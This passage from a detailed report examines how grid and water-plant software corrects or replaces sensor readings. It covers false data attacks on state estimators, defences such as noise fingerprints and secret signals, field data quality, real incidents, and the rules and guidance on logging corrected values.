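| 200 | No solution | – | – |

An error of 150 megawatts in the reading, more than half the line's nominal flow, raised no bad data alarm. The false reading was 135.2 megawatts and the estimate was 137.5. Even with the software's nonlinear model, this difference of 2.3 megawatts was too small to trigger the alarm.

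At 200 megawatts, the estimator no longer converged (its repeated approximations never settled on an answer). Operators would notice the missing solution but might not suspect an attack, because ordinary telemetry faults can also stop an estimator from working.

The false data also caused contingency analysis, which tests whether the grid could survive the loss of a component, to give 27 warnings instead of 2. Teixeira and colleagues point out that such warnings could lead an operator to take corrective action, which in this case would address a problem that did not exist. They leave open whether the simplifications in their false data caused the increase. Attacks do not always trigger warnings, and in one of Chu and colleagues' cases the simulated control room showed no problem.

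The study concludes that utilities should take these attacks seriously and improve bad data detection and the protection of measurements. Even adding every possible meter would not fully protect any reading that was previously vulnerable. The researchers also acknowledge that their attacker needed detailed knowledge of the network and access to equipment at several substations. They say someone with those resources could probably do more damage in other ways.

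The software gave every measurement equal weight. A utility that weights each measurement by its meter's accuracy might see alarms at different error sizes, so the 150-megawatt figure applies only to this set-up.

Newer experiments connect simulated grids to working equipment or software, an approach called hardware-in-the-loop testing. *Attack-Resiliency Analytics for Wide-Area Control Systems in Smart Grids* (2026) describes a real-time simulator that sends data from a 39-bus grid to openPDC, a working phasor data concentrator, over the standard C37.118 protocol. Such a set-up could test whether the concentrator hides false readings when it fills gaps in the data.

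### Sensor noise as a fingerprint

Researchers can test defences on physical equipment in small water plants. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) describes two of the main test plants. Secure Water Treatment (SWaT) purifies five gallons a minute in six stages. Water Distribution (WADI) has 127 sensor and actuator channels and models a city supply network.

In *NoiSense*, Ahmed, Mathur and Ochoa (2017) used both plants to test whether a sensor can be identified by its noise. Tiny manufacturing differences give even sensors of the same model different patterns of random fluctuations. For example, one meter's readings might typically stray by 1.0 unit and another's by 1.3. The software calculates eight statistics from a batch of readings, including the size of the fluctuations and how they are spread across frequencies. A classifier then compares these statistics with earlier records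 from each sensor.

The test covered 21 sensors in the plants and 23 cheap ones on a laboratory bench. The software identified the right sensor 90% to 99% of the time, depending on the type of sensor. However, it only had to choose among sensors of the same type, and the 99% result came from a group of only two sensors.

The software identified 20 cheap ultrasonic sensors, which reported once a second, with 96.4% accuracy from 120-second batches of data. If every mismatch raised an alarm, each sensor would cause about 26 false alarms a day on average. The least recognisable sensor, which the software identified correctly 86% of the time, would cause about 100.

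The fingerprints of the treatment plant's level sensors remained usable for six months. *NoiSense* still recommends retraining the classifier after each maintenance cycle, and warns that wear and harsher conditions in a real plant could change the noise. *Process Skew* (Ahmed, Prakash and colleagues, 2020) adds that the method works for level sensors only when the water is still, because moving water adds noise. The method also cannot detect replayed recordings, which contain the genuine sensor's noise.

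### Secret changes to readings

A defender can expose a replayed recording by adding an unpredictable pattern to the sensor readings. In *Distort to Detect, not Affect*, Sourav and Chen (2022) propose raising or lowering each reading by a small amount, such as 0.5% of the sensor's range, in a sequence known only to the sensor and the defender. A small device could make these changes physically, without a sensor upgrade. On a system that peaks at 50 kilowatts, for example, it could vary the load by 250 watts in either direction.

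Suppose a house uses a steady 1,000 watts and ε is 40 watts. The reading rises by 80 watts, from 960 to 1,040, when the sequence switches from "lower" to "raise", and falls by 80 when it switches back. The average difference between these two kinds of step is 160 watts, or 4ε. If an attacker has replaced the sensor's readings without knowing the sequence, the difference should be close to zero. The software raises an alarm if the difference is outside 2ε to 6ε. It ignores large jumps, such as those from an appliance switching on, because they would obscure the pattern.

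Sourav and Chen tested the method with simulated attacks on recorded data, not in a working plant. With household power readings taken every second, 30 seconds of data gave a false alarm rate of 0.19% and missed at most 0.95% of attacks. With readings taken every minute at a solar farm, an hour of data gave no false alarms in 10,000 trials and missed at most 0.12%. A simpler method that compared average readings needed about 20,000 household readings, or five and a half hours, to get both error rates below 1%.

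Repeating the 30-second household test all day would still produce five or six false alarms. Waiting 150 seconds would probably avoid most of them, since 10,000 trials at that length produced no false positives or false negatives.

The researchers did not measure how the method affects control. The effect should be small because the changes average out to zero, but a controller close to a switching point might sometimes act slightly early or late. The method is designed for attackers who replace a sensor's readings completely. It could miss an attacker who alters genuine readings on the way to the control room, because the altered readings could still contain the secret pattern.

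### Secret changes to valves and pumps

The defender can also put the secret pattern into commands, like the test signals that Pasqualetti and colleagues analysed. In *A Practical Physical Watermarking Approach to Detect Replay Attacks in a CPS*, Ahmed, Palleti and Mishra (2022) tried this at WADI by randomly varying the inlet valves of six tanks between 25% and 45% open. Genuine flow readings rose and fell with the valves, but replayed ones did not.

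With 250 readings, the test detected every replay at five tanks and 71% of replays at the sixth. With ten readings, it detected 53% to 88% of replays, depending on the tank. The results table lists missed attacks but not false alarms.

This method interferes with control much more than small changes to readings do. Minor valve movements did not show up in the flow readings, and opening a valve beyond 45% added little flow. The researchers had to override the normal controllers, and they aimed to meet each tank's demand only on average. Frequent valve movements also use energy and cause wear, although the researchers expect modern valves to withstand them. The method does not suit some equipment, such as valves that switch rapidly between fully open and fully closed.

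The software in *Time Constant* (Ahmed, Prakash and colleagues, 2024) detects attacks by measuring how long a valve or pump takes to act and how long the flow takes to settle. In ten hours of live tests at SWaT, it detected 391 of 521 attacks, or 75%. Detection rates by attack type ranged from 17%, for a type that involved no valve or pump operation, to 100%.

They also tested secret delays in a valve command as a defence against replayed readings. A delay of 5 seconds was hard to distinguish from noise, and reliable detection required more than 35 seconds. The tank keeps filling or draining during the delay, which limits how long the delay can safely last. The tank had 200 millimetres between its normal upper level and overflowing, so if the water rose by 1 millimetre a second, the delay would have to be shorter than 200 seconds.

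*A Survey of Cybersecurity of Digital Manufacturing* (2020) reports trials of secret signals on a laboratory process control system and a real autonomous vehicle. Rubio-Hernan, Rodolfo-Mejias and Garcia-Alfaro (*Security of Cyber-Physical Systems*, 2017) built a small SCADA testbed from Lego controllers and Raspberry Pi computers. They expected a secret signal to expose replayed data, but not necessarily an attacker who had learned how the system responds.

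### What correction could do to these signals

None of these papers reports a test with a correction step before the detector, but some of the effects can be worked out from how each detector works.

Filling gaps in sensor data would interfere with noise fingerprints, as it would with Liu, Wu and Liu's test for missing noise. *NoiSense* treats a constant reading as a sign of an attack or a fault, so the detector could raise an alarm whenever software repeats the last good value during an ordinary communication failure, unless the repeated value is flagged for the detector to skip.

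Averaging might do less harm. If the noise is independent from one reading to the next, averaging ten readings reduces fluctuations of 1.0 and 1.3 units to about 0.32 and 0.41, so the second sensor is still 30% noisier than the first. But 120 readings would then contain only about 12 independent values and lose much of their frequency detail. Engineers would at least have to retrain the classifier on averaged data.

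Small secret changes are more easily disrupted by correction. If software replaced each reading with the average of that reading and the previous one, the expected difference in Sourav and Chen's test would fall from 4ε to ε. This is below the alarm limit of 2ε, so the detector would keep raising alarms about a genuine sensor. Engineers could adjust the limits if they knew about the averaging, but a correction step that changed only some readings would be harder to allow for.

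Slower signals, such as changes in valve position or a 35-second delay, should still be detectable after brief averaging. *Detection of Cyber-Physical Faults and Intrusions from Physical Correlations* (2016) averages readings to separate slow trends from unusual behaviour, and recommends an averaging period close to the expected length of the attack or fault. A much longer period would probably average out the signal.

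Smoothing can also help a detector. Hashemi, Verdugo German and colleagues (2019), in *Filtering Approaches for Dealing with Noise in Anomaly Detection*, calculated what happens when a filter removes fast fluctuations from the residual before the alarm test. The variance of the noise is multiplied by about

τω / (2√2)

where τ is the time between readings and ω is the filter's cut-off frequency. If τω is 0.1, the typical size of the noise falls to about 19% of its original value, so slow errors are easier to detect. Fast errors become harder to detect because the filter weakens them too.

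The closest test of a correction step is a simulation in *From Static to Dynamic Anomaly Detection* (2019), in which an attacker blocks data and the system fills each gap with the last value it received. The study's detector still identified the attack. This is encouraging for detectors that use a model of the system's behaviour, but it provides no evidence about noise fingerprints or secret patterns.

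Running the detector on raw readings would avoid these problems. The live detector in *Time Constant* received data every second from the plant's historian, a database of past readings. If a control system stores only corrected values in its historian, a detector connected the same way will never receive the raw readings.

### What a small plant can show

Running attacks on physical equipment can expose mistakes in predictions based on data alone. *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems* (2025) reports tests of 24 predicted attacks on a working testbed. Nineteen had a real effect, two had none within the few minutes allowed, and three turned out to be normal plant behaviour.

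These experiments can also reveal practical limits, like the 35-second delay, that might not be obvious from equations. But those limits depend on each plant's pipes, valves and sensors, so another plant might need a longer delay or have less time before a tank overflows.

The conditions are also simpler than those in a public water system. At WADI, the researchers set the same constant demand for all six tanks and had only about 120 minutes of usable time in each run. Real customers change their water use throughout the day, which could make a secret valve pattern harder to recognise. A few weeks of testing cannot show how years of wear would affect the results.

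Many studies reuse the same recordings. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026), which describes a machine-learning detector, still uses SWaT data from 2015 that contains 41 attacks. Shared data makes detectors easier to compare, but researchers may gradually tailor their methods to the quirks of one small plant.

A water testbed cannot show how a correction step would handle coordinated false readings across a power grid with thousands of meters. Testing this would require full-scale control-room software, realistic data faults, and a record of which readings the software changed and whether operators noticed.

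## Field data and recorded incidents

Records from working grids contain the frozen values, mislabelled channels and long gaps that most simulations leave out. These records show how much correction the data needs on an ordinary day and how hard it can be to tell a fault from a real event.

### How often sensor data is wrong

Li and colleagues relied on papers published in 2019 and 2023 for their estimate that 10% to 30% of PMU readings at China Southern Power Grid are anomalous or missing. Zhu and Hill (2020), in *Cost-Effective Bad Synchrophasor Data Detection Based on Unsupervised Time Series Data Analytics*, gave the same range for China's grids in general and credited it to practitioners there. They also gave 10% to 17% for California's grid operator, a range that a presentation from PSERC, a US research centre for power systems, dates to 2011. The rates may have changed since.

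A PMU that reports 30 times a second sends about 2.6 million sets of readings a day. Even at the low end of these ranges, if 10% are faulty, one device sends about 260,000 faulty sets a day, so software has to deal with them.

In the eastern US records that Cheng and colleagues examined, most of the 188 PMUs lacked between 5% and 20% of their key measurements over 2016 and 2017, and a few lacked one type of measurement entirely. Other faults produced believable numbers. Eighteen PMUs reported a frequency of exactly 60 hertz, four of them constantly and the rest from time to time. The frequency of a real grid always varies slightly, so these readings contained no information, but they would pass a check against normal limits. In July 2016, as many as 57 PMUs seem to have had voltage values in their current or frequency channels.

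The status word that should warn of such problems was nonzero in only 2% of the dataset, and most of those warnings concerned clock synchronisation. When a clock problem was the only one reported, fewer than half of the PMUs also set the error flag.

*A multi criteria method for continuous PMU data quality evaluation* (2026), which draws on experience with Brazil's grid, warns that filtering by the standard quality flags alone would miss some outliers. El Mrabet and Ranganathan likewise call the flags necessary but not sufficient.

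How well software can repair a gap in sensor data depends on the gap's length and the quantity measured. In *Data quality issues for synchrophasor applications Part I*, Huang, Li and colleagues recorded four weeks of data losses on a network of sensors that reported ten times a second. About 95% of the gaps covered one to three reports, or at most 0.3 seconds. Software can often fill such a gap accurately from the values on either side. Cheng and colleagues consider it almost impossible to recreate the original data when a large block is missing. They find interpolation more promising for voltage and frequency than for phase angles, which are very difficult to repair.

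Deciding which data to repair can be harder than repairing them. Zhu and Hill give an example from three neighbouring buses in China Southern's grid. In a short recording from one bus, the voltage dropped to zero four times and dipped moderately twice. The zeros were clearly lost data, but even an experienced engineer might not have known from that bus alone whether the dips were real. The first dip also appeared at the other two buses, so Zhu and Hill concluded it was probably a physical disturbance. The second appeared at only one bus, and they judged it bad data.

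Their detection method automates this comparison. It looks for the closest match to each short stretch of signal among others from the same area, and flags any stretch without a good match. Like the bad data test, it relies on agreement between readings. Zhu and Hill acknowledge that false data closely resembling a real state of the system could be very hard to distinguish from real data.

### A learned estimator on a utility's data

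Moshtagh and colleagues, from Arizona State University and the Electric Power Research Institute, tested their learned estimator on recorded phasor measurement unit (PMU) data from an unnamed US utility. To their knowledge, this was the first systematic test of such an estimator on field PMU data.

The studied part of the grid has 1,493 buses. Phasor measurement units (PMUs) monitor about 133 of them, or 9%, so PMU readings alone do not determine the grid's state. A machine-learning estimator can still produce an estimate because it has learned how the unmonitored buses usually behave.

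The utility supplied two SCADA snapshots a day, taken at 2:00 and 2:30 p.m. The researchers used about 70 of them, from 12 July to 15 August, when one network layout was dominant. They worked out how each load tended to vary, drew 25,000 random combinations of loads, and calculated the resulting voltages. They then trained the neural network to estimate all 2,986 voltage magnitudes and angles from the readings the PMUs would have given.

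The field test ran from 2:25 to 2:30 p.m. on 15 August and collected about 300 samples, one per second. Nobody knows the true state of a working grid, so the researchers checked the estimates against two substitutes. At buses with PMUs, they compared the estimates with the PMU readings. For the whole grid, they compared the five-minute average of the estimates with the 2:30 SCADA snapshot, which is itself approximate.

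They tested one version of the network that used only voltage readings and another that also used currents. The average errors were:

| Test | Angle, voltage only | Magnitude, voltage only | Angle, voltage and current | Magnitude, voltage and current |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated data | 0.042° | 0.250% | 0.041° | 0.202% |
| Field data, training loads varied as in past records | 1.274° | 0.688% | 0.851° | 0.396% |
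| Field data, training loads varied by 5% | 0.209° | 0.150% | 0.177° | 0.083% |

The version with currents had larger errors on field data than on simulated data, roughly double for magnitude and about 21 times as large for angle. Other estimators that have done well in simulation might lose a similar amount of accuracy on a real grid.

The researchers used the accuracy standard for PMUs as a benchmark. It allows an error equivalent to about 1% in magnitude or 0.573 degrees in angle. The magnitudes met the standard in every test, but in the field the angles met it only when the training loads varied by 5%.

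That last result is weaker than it looks because the researchers tested the network on the same 2:30 snapshot whose loads they had varied to make the training data. A network that always output the average state from its training data, whatever its inputs, would probably have scored well too, and the results include no such comparison. In daily use, engineers would also have to choose the narrow training range before they knew the conditions.

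Before the PMU data reached the network, software removed missing, frozen and zero values. It then rescaled each signal using its own recent readings, because field instruments have offsets that the simulated training data lacked. Rescaling should remove a steady calibration error, but it could also hide part of a real, lasting change, because readings that stay at a new level eventually become the baseline.

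Another correction step replaced outliers with the training average in less than 33 milliseconds, fast enough for a PMU that reports 30 times a second. At five buses with PMUs, this step greatly reduced the error in the estimated voltage. The study does not report how many readings the step replaced or how many of those were sound. Five minutes of data from one August afternoon also cannot show whether the training average is a good substitute in an emergency. The same doubt applies to the simulated tests of similar correction.

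Operators using the tested version would not know which readings the software had replaced. Moshtagh and colleagues leave flagging these readings for operators to future work. They also leave out changes in network layout, component loss, and extreme events. They mention cyberattacks as a possible cause of bad readings but did not test a deliberate attack.

The study shows that the network is fast enough to use, taking about 0.0002 seconds per estimate. It also avoids iterative calculations, which might fail to converge. Its accuracy is still unknown in conditions that differ much from its training data.

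### What one grid operator has deployed

Moshtagh and colleagues worked with recorded data, not in a live control room. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, a review published in August 2025, lists what a large grid operator was using in practice.

ERCOT had two working machine-learning tools. One forecasts the energy stored in the grid's batteries, and the other forecasts the consumption of large customers with flexible demand. Neither estimates the state of the grid or replaces the telemetry that operators see.

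The forecasting tools clean their input data before training by looking for missing, inconsistent and noisy values. The models retrain every day on the previous ten days of data, so an error that gets through the cleaning could influence them for ten days. In a typical week, the average hour-ahead forecast error was about 6% for battery energy and 7% for flexible demand, but the error for flexible demand rose to 16% in the evening. Errors this large could make a small fault in the input data hard to notice.

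A third tool is meant to find the causes of unusual electricity prices. ERCOT's review lists market anomaly detection among the techniques already deployed, but then describes this tool as still in development. The existing checks use fixed rules, which ERCOT calls slow and prone to error. Most price anomalies came from wrong inputs to the dispatch program, which decides how much each generator should produce. Some problems "could remain undetected for over six months".

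These errors occurred in a market where many companies have a financial reason to look for mistakes. An error that doesn't visibly affect anyone's income might last even longer.

ERCOT's *M-A052026-01 Potential Price Correction* (2026) describes a software defect in the step that validates inputs to the dispatch program. For some customers that can cut their demand to help the grid, this step wrongly set the telemetered response speed to zero. As a result, some of them received no awards for providing reserves. The defect affected operations for 21 days, from 29 April to 19 May 2026.

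In this documented case, a correction step replaced usable data with incorrect zeros for weeks. The cause was a software defect, not an attack, and it affected a reserve market, not the state estimate. But the dispatch program used the zeros as real data.

ERCOT's *M-A020526-01 Potential Price Correction* (2026) describes a related failure that lasted longer. From 17 December 2025 to 29 January 2026, the dispatch program did not set certain generators' schedules equal to their telemetered output. An automatic comparison of the two should have exposed the mismatch much sooner.

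ERCOT's list of possible future uses of machine learning includes finding telemetry that doesn't match a source's usual behaviour. ERCOT says adoption has been slow, partly because engineers find it hard to see how a model reaches its results. Much of its data is also incomplete, inconsistent or hard to access. Other operators may be further ahead, and ERCOT may have added tools since August 2025, so the list does not establish how common AI correction is in control rooms.

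### The state estimator in the 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The joint US-Canadian task force that investigated it found that a state estimator had been ineffective for most of the afternoon. The estimator belonged to the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), which was responsible for monitoring part of the affected region.

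Shortly after noon, the estimator produced a solution that disagreed too much with the measurements because its model still showed a line in service that was out. An analyst switched off the program's automatic five-minute runs while looking for the problem, corrected the line's status and got a good solution, but forgot to turn the automatic runs back on. By the time staff noticed, at about 2:40 p.m., another line had tripped, and the model had that line's status wrong too. The estimator returned to full automatic operation only minutes before the cascade of failures began.

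The estimator was one of several contributing factors. The alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, had also failed, and power lines had sagged into trees that the company had not cut back.

The large mismatch was a valid warning to the analyst, and the trouble came from how people handled it. Nobody falsified any data, and correction did not hide the problem. The case is also a real example of an outdated network model making accurate measurements look false, which can cause them to be rejected.

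### Attacks on Natanz, Ukraine and Poland

Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, is the best-known example of false normal readings. It damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz by changing their speed, and hid the damage by sending the monitoring system normal readings recorded earlier. It did not depend on a state estimator or a correction step to make those readings believable.

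The 2015 and 2016 attacks on Ukraine's grid show that intruders can reach grid controls, but both relied on false commands and did not depend on deceiving a state estimator. In December 2015, attackers took remote control of operators' computers at three distribution companies and opened circuit breakers, cutting power to about 225,000 customers for several hours. They also disabled communication equipment, so staff had to go to substations and restore power by hand. A year later, malware opened breakers at a transmission substation near Kyiv and caused an outage of about an hour.

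The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of Poland's national incident response teams, describes coordinated attacks in the country on 29 December 2025. The attackers damaged the remote terminal units at 30 or more wind and solar farms. Grid operators lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating electricity. According to the national transmission operator, the attack did not affect grid stability. Analyses indicated that even losing the output of all 30 farms would not have affected it at the time.

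The same attackers tried to destroy data at a large heat and power plant that serves nearly half a million customers, but security software blocked them. Someone had broken into the plant's network months earlier and searched for its industrial control systems. CERT Polska could not fully confirm that the same group carried out both intrusions.

CERT Polska compares the attacks to arson. When communication with many sites stops, as it did in these attacks, a control centre knows that it has lost data and can mark any estimates it uses instead. But the attackers also reached the equipment that supplies measurements, and an intruder with that access might be able to falsify the measurements.

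In August 2026, CERT Polska (2026) disclosed in its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* that the campaign had also hit a second, smaller heat and power plant, which supplies heat to about 50,000 residents. The attackers stopped the plant's controllers, and a steam turbine and a water treatment system shut down. The operators recovered quickly, and no customers lost heat or electricity.

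### Why a lack of reports is weak evidence

None of the attacks described above is known to have worked by getting false readings through a state estimator or an AI correction step. This fits the argument by Teixeira et al. and Chu et al. that someone with enough access for such an attack could often do damage more directly. But the case of the second Polish plant shows that even a disruptive attack can easily go unnoticed.

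Contractors were doing maintenance on site when the turbine stopped, so the company assumed they had made a mistake and reported the event for information only. CERT Polska investigated it as a possible cyberattack because it knew about the other attacks.

The investigation took more than three months, partly because so much evidence was gone. The operators shortened the outage by restoring the controllers to their factory settings and reloading the control programs from backups. This deleted the controllers' logs, and the manufacturer confirmed that they could not be recovered. The attackers had also damaged the device they used to enter the network, and a laboratory could not recover any data from it. Investigators had to work backwards from the effects, using records from other parts of the network and from a mobile phone operator.

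That attack stopped a turbine, but a false reading that passes the usual checks may leave only a slightly wrong estimate. If the grid later runs inefficiently or a line overloads, engineers would first consider many ordinary explanations, such as a drifting meter or an outdated network model. If the correction step did not keep the original readings, engineers may have no way to rule out an attack.

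ERCOT's experience suggests that this could take a long time even when nobody is trying to hide the error. The status words that Cheng and colleagues examined also flagged almost none of the physically unreasonable values, so an investigator who searched only flagged data would have missed most of the evidence.

Outsiders have little data to check. Huang and colleagues noted in 2016 that there were no detailed public statistics on lost PMU data, partly because of confidentiality. Cheng and colleagues describe their dataset as one of very few recordings from hundreds of PMUs that the owners have shared with researchers. A utility that found a successful attack on its state estimator might have security reasons not to publish the details.

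A lack of reported attacks is more reassuring if a real attack would be likely to become public. Suppose an engineer initially believes there is a 10% chance that at least one such attack has happened. If an attack would have had a 90% chance of becoming public, the lack of reports should lower the engineer's estimate to about 1%. If that chance were only 5%, the estimate should fall only to about 9.5%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real chance of an attack becoming public.

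The same problem distorts comparisons between types of attack. Blackouts and broken equipment prompt investigations, so public records probably overstate the share of attacks that are openly destructive. The records cannot show whether, or how often, intruders have tried less visible methods.

CERT Polska concludes from the second plant that companies should report unexplained failures and disruptions as well as confirmed incidents. Reports involving sensor data would be much more useful if they included the original readings alongside the corrected ones.

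## Rules and official guidance on corrected data

North American rules require power companies to show control-room operators how good their data is, but do not require them to keep the readings that a correction step replaced. From December 2027, European law will require some AI systems to keep logs. Official guidance already recommends such logs, but neither the law nor the guidance specifies what a record of a corrected reading should contain.

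### What grid operators must see

The main North American rule is the reliability standard TOP-010-1, NERC's *Real-time Reliability Monitoring and Analysis Capabilities*. NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes standards for the grid that become binding once regulators approve them. This one applies to transmission operators, which run the high-voltage network, and to balancing authorities, which keep supply equal to demand. Each company must have a procedure that includes:

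- criteria for judging the quality of real-time data
- a way to indicate that quality to the people running the grid
- steps for resolving problems with whoever supplied the data, if the problems affect the company's analysis of the grid

Transmission operators need a similar procedure for the quality of their analysis, including state estimation. NERC's example criteria include whether the calculation converged and how far its results differ from the readings. Companies must also have a monitor that warns operators when their alarm software fails, as FirstEnergy's did in 2003.

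The standard lets the company choose which values need a quality indicator and what form it takes, with colour codes and data flags given as examples. NERC lists four kinds of problem that a company's criteria may cover: readings outside a set range, readings not updated in time, values entered by hand to override telemetry, and data "otherwise identified as invalid or suspect".

A value that software fills in can avoid all four criteria. If the software replaces a reading of 110 with 100, the new value is in range, up to date and not manually entered, and it counts as suspect only if something marks it that way. A careful company would add automatic replacements to its criteria, and ERCOT's "SE_REPLACED" marker shows that this is practical, but the standard does not require it.

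The standard's retention periods don't cover original readings either, only evidence that a company followed its procedures. In British Columbia's edition, companies keep most of this evidence for the current and previous calendar years, but they keep operator logs and voice recordings for only 90 days and evidence about the quality of analysis for 30 days. ERCOT found that some pricing problems could go unnoticed for more than six months. By then, a company that kept its operator logs for the minimum period would have deleted them.

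US regulators take data quality seriously. NERC wanted to rate violations of the data requirements as a "medium" risk because it thought they were unlikely to cause cascading failures. In its *Order Approving Reliability Standards* (2016), the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) cited the 2003 blackout and insisted on "high". It saw no sense in giving data accuracy a lower risk rating than the grid monitoring that depends on it. The US edition of the standard, TOP-010-1(i), has the higher rating.

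### Protection between control centres

A separate standard, CIP-012, protects real-time data sent between control centres. Ahmad explains the rules in *CIP-012 Remote Connectivity* for Texas RE, which oversees compliance with NERC's standards in Texas. The first version made companies identify how they prevent unauthorised disclosure and modification of the data, where they apply those protections, and who is responsible for what when different companies own the two control centres. The current version, CIP-012-2, took effect on July 1, 2026. According to FERC, it adds protection for the availability of data in transit and measures to start recovering lost links.

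These protections make it harder to alter readings on one part of their route. They don't cover the link between a substation's meters and the first control centre, and they can't show whether a reading was true when it entered the protected link. If a falsified meter reports 110, encryption delivers that value intact. If the sending company's software has already changed it to 100, the receiving centre receives only the 100. This matters for a grid operator like ERCOT, which receives all its telemetry through other companies' control systems.

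The new availability rules may help a little with correction, because fewer lost links would mean fewer gaps for software to fill.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, published in 2024, treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a *safety component* in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, among other services. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Companies that supply or use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months.

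Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which they can achieve through measures such as backup and fail-safe plans. They must also resist outsiders' attempts to manipulate them, including inputs designed to make a model err.

These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the new date for high-risk systems of this kind is December 2, 2027, and that the obligations on risk management, data governance and human oversight are unchanged. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendments mostly provided more time. In *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, European Parliament Research expects the whole Act to be in effect in 2028.

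Whether a correction step is a safety component is debatable. The Act's definition includes components whose failure endangers health, safety or property. A utility could argue that software that fills gaps in PMU data only gives operators a clearer picture. A regulator could answer that operators and dispatch programs act on the software's output. The argument for including the software is stronger if corrected values reach equipment without further checks.

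The EU AI Act doesn't specify that logs must include the original sensor reading, even for a system that clearly qualifies as high-risk. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the input data that produced a match. The logging rules may also not apply to older software for years, because the Act mostly exempts systems already on the market until their design changes significantly.

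### The 2025 joint guidance

The most relevant official advice is voluntary. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) comes from nine agencies in seven countries, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and Australia's cyber security centre. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical processes. The document states that it imposes no requirements. The November 2024 white paper on AI from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) is not binding either, since only approved standards are binding.

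The agencies advise companies to make an inventory of their AI components and everything that relies on them, and to log the inputs and outputs of both. Their example audit trail, for predictive maintenance software, includes timestamps, inputs and outputs. They also want logs to identify the AI separately from human users and ordinary machines. For corrected data, this would show whether a neural network produced a value or an engineer entered it.

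The benefit of logging depends on where in the chain it starts. In the system that Moshtagh and colleagues tested, one program replaced outlying readings before the neural network ran. A log of the network's inputs would therefore contain the substitutes instead of the outliers the meters sent. To preserve the evidence, the company would have to log the readings before the first correction step.

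The guidance also recommends training staff to validate AI outputs against other sources, such as vibration or temperature sensors, voltage readings and their own senses. This advice is the most relevant to false acceptance, which leaves no entry in a log of corrections. A technician with a separate instrument can still find the error if the attacker could not also have altered that instrument.

The advice on updating models gives another reason to mark corrected values. The agencies recommend refining models with new operating data and list dependence on synthetic data as a risk. If a model fills in missing readings and engineers later train it on the completed records, it learns partly from its own estimates. Flags would let the engineers exclude the filled-in values from training.

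The guidance focuses on machine learning, but the agencies say companies may also apply it to traditional statistical methods, which would include the standard bad data test. It does not specifically discuss replacing sensor readings. The agencies acknowledge that international AI standards are mostly written for office computing, so companies that run physical equipment have few technical standards to follow.

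### A record of one correction

These documents, together with the field evidence, suggest what a useful record would contain. The following invented entry uses the three-meter example, in which a faulty first meter reads 110 and the other two read 101 and 99:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | Meter 1 |
| Time of reading | 14 March, 14:05:10 |
| Original value | 110, marked "valid" by the meter |
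| Replacement | 100 |
| Time of replacement | 14 March, 14:05:12 |
| Reason | Normalised residual of 8.2, above the limit of 3 |
| Readings behind the replacement | Meter 2 (101) and meter 3 (99), both as received |
| Software | State estimator 4.2, with the network model saved at 06:00 |
| Flag on the operator's screen | "Replaced by estimator" |
| Follow-up | Portable meter read 100 at 15:30, so meter 1 is faulty |

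The gap between the two times is how long other programs could have been using the original value. Here, any program that read the data in the first two seconds received 110, so its results may need checking.

The software version matters because the same readings can produce a different replacement after an update. ERCOT retrains its forecasting models every day. If a correction model were also retrained daily, an investigator would need to know which day's version was running. The entry also identifies the network model, since an outdated one, like MISO's in 2003, can make accurate readings look false. If a correction step discarded good readings because of an outdated model, an engineer could find the mistake by checking the saved model.

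Listing the readings that the replacement is based on would also show whether any of them were themselves substitutes. If meter 2's value of 101 were a substitute, the replacement would have less support than it seems to.

A log would also help in the earlier case of false rejection, where the meters read 110, 111 and 99. It would wrongly list the accurate reading of 99 as an error, replaced by 110.5, but it would preserve the original value. A technician who checked the third meter and found it sound would then have good reason to suspect the other two. With silent correction, the file would contain only 110, 111 and 110.5, which appear to agree.

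To investigate a false acceptance, companies also need an archive of all readings as they arrived. Storage is a minor obstacle, since the 11 terabytes of PMU data that Cheng and colleagues examined would fit on one large hard drive.

Security is a more serious concern. CISA and its partners warn that centralised operating data can help an attacker plan a more targeted attack, and earlier research suggests that past measurements can reveal parts of the network model. An archive of original readings therefore needs encryption and strict access controls. CISA and its partners prefer systems that push data out of the control network without allowing permanent access back in. Such an archive would also survive a factory reset like the one that erased the controllers' logs in Poland.

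Old equipment makes all of this harder. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security*, quotes the security consultant John Strand, who objects that such recommendations often ignore how hard it is to replace or even isolate systems that have run for decades. His criticism is fair for flags, because a control centre that accepts only the 2011 PMU format cannot receive flags for individual signals. But the company could archive the readings and their flags before translating them into that format, and leave the old control centre as it is.

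### Too many flags

The main objection to flagging every correction is that operators would stop paying attention. If 10% of the readings from a PMU that reports 30 times a second are faulty, software might make 260,000 corrections a day for that one device. CISA and its partners list alarm errors among the risks of AI because these errors distract operators and can lead to further mistakes. Attack detectors would add more alarms, and even a fairly accurate one could interrupt an operator 18 times a day.

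Software can log every correction without sounding an alarm for each one, though. It can put a small mark beside each replaced value and sound an alarm only when a correction could change a decision. NERC's standard already sets similar priorities. Companies have to take up a data problem with the supplier only if it affects their analysis of the grid, and they can handle less important problems under their own practices.

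Grouping substituted readings by outage also helps. If a PMU's link fails for 20 minutes, software may fill in 36,000 sets of readings, but the operator needs to know only that the link is down and that the values on the screen are estimates. The log can store the outage as one event and list the individual substitutes under it.

Alarms could also depend on what is unusual for each device. A meter that normally needs correction 10% of the time might trigger an alarm at 30%, and several neighbouring meters that suddenly need correction together might trigger one sooner. The joint guidance supports this kind of tuning. It advises companies to compare a system's false positives with the base rate of true positives, and its example specification calls for few false alarms and for alarms with enough context for operators to act on.

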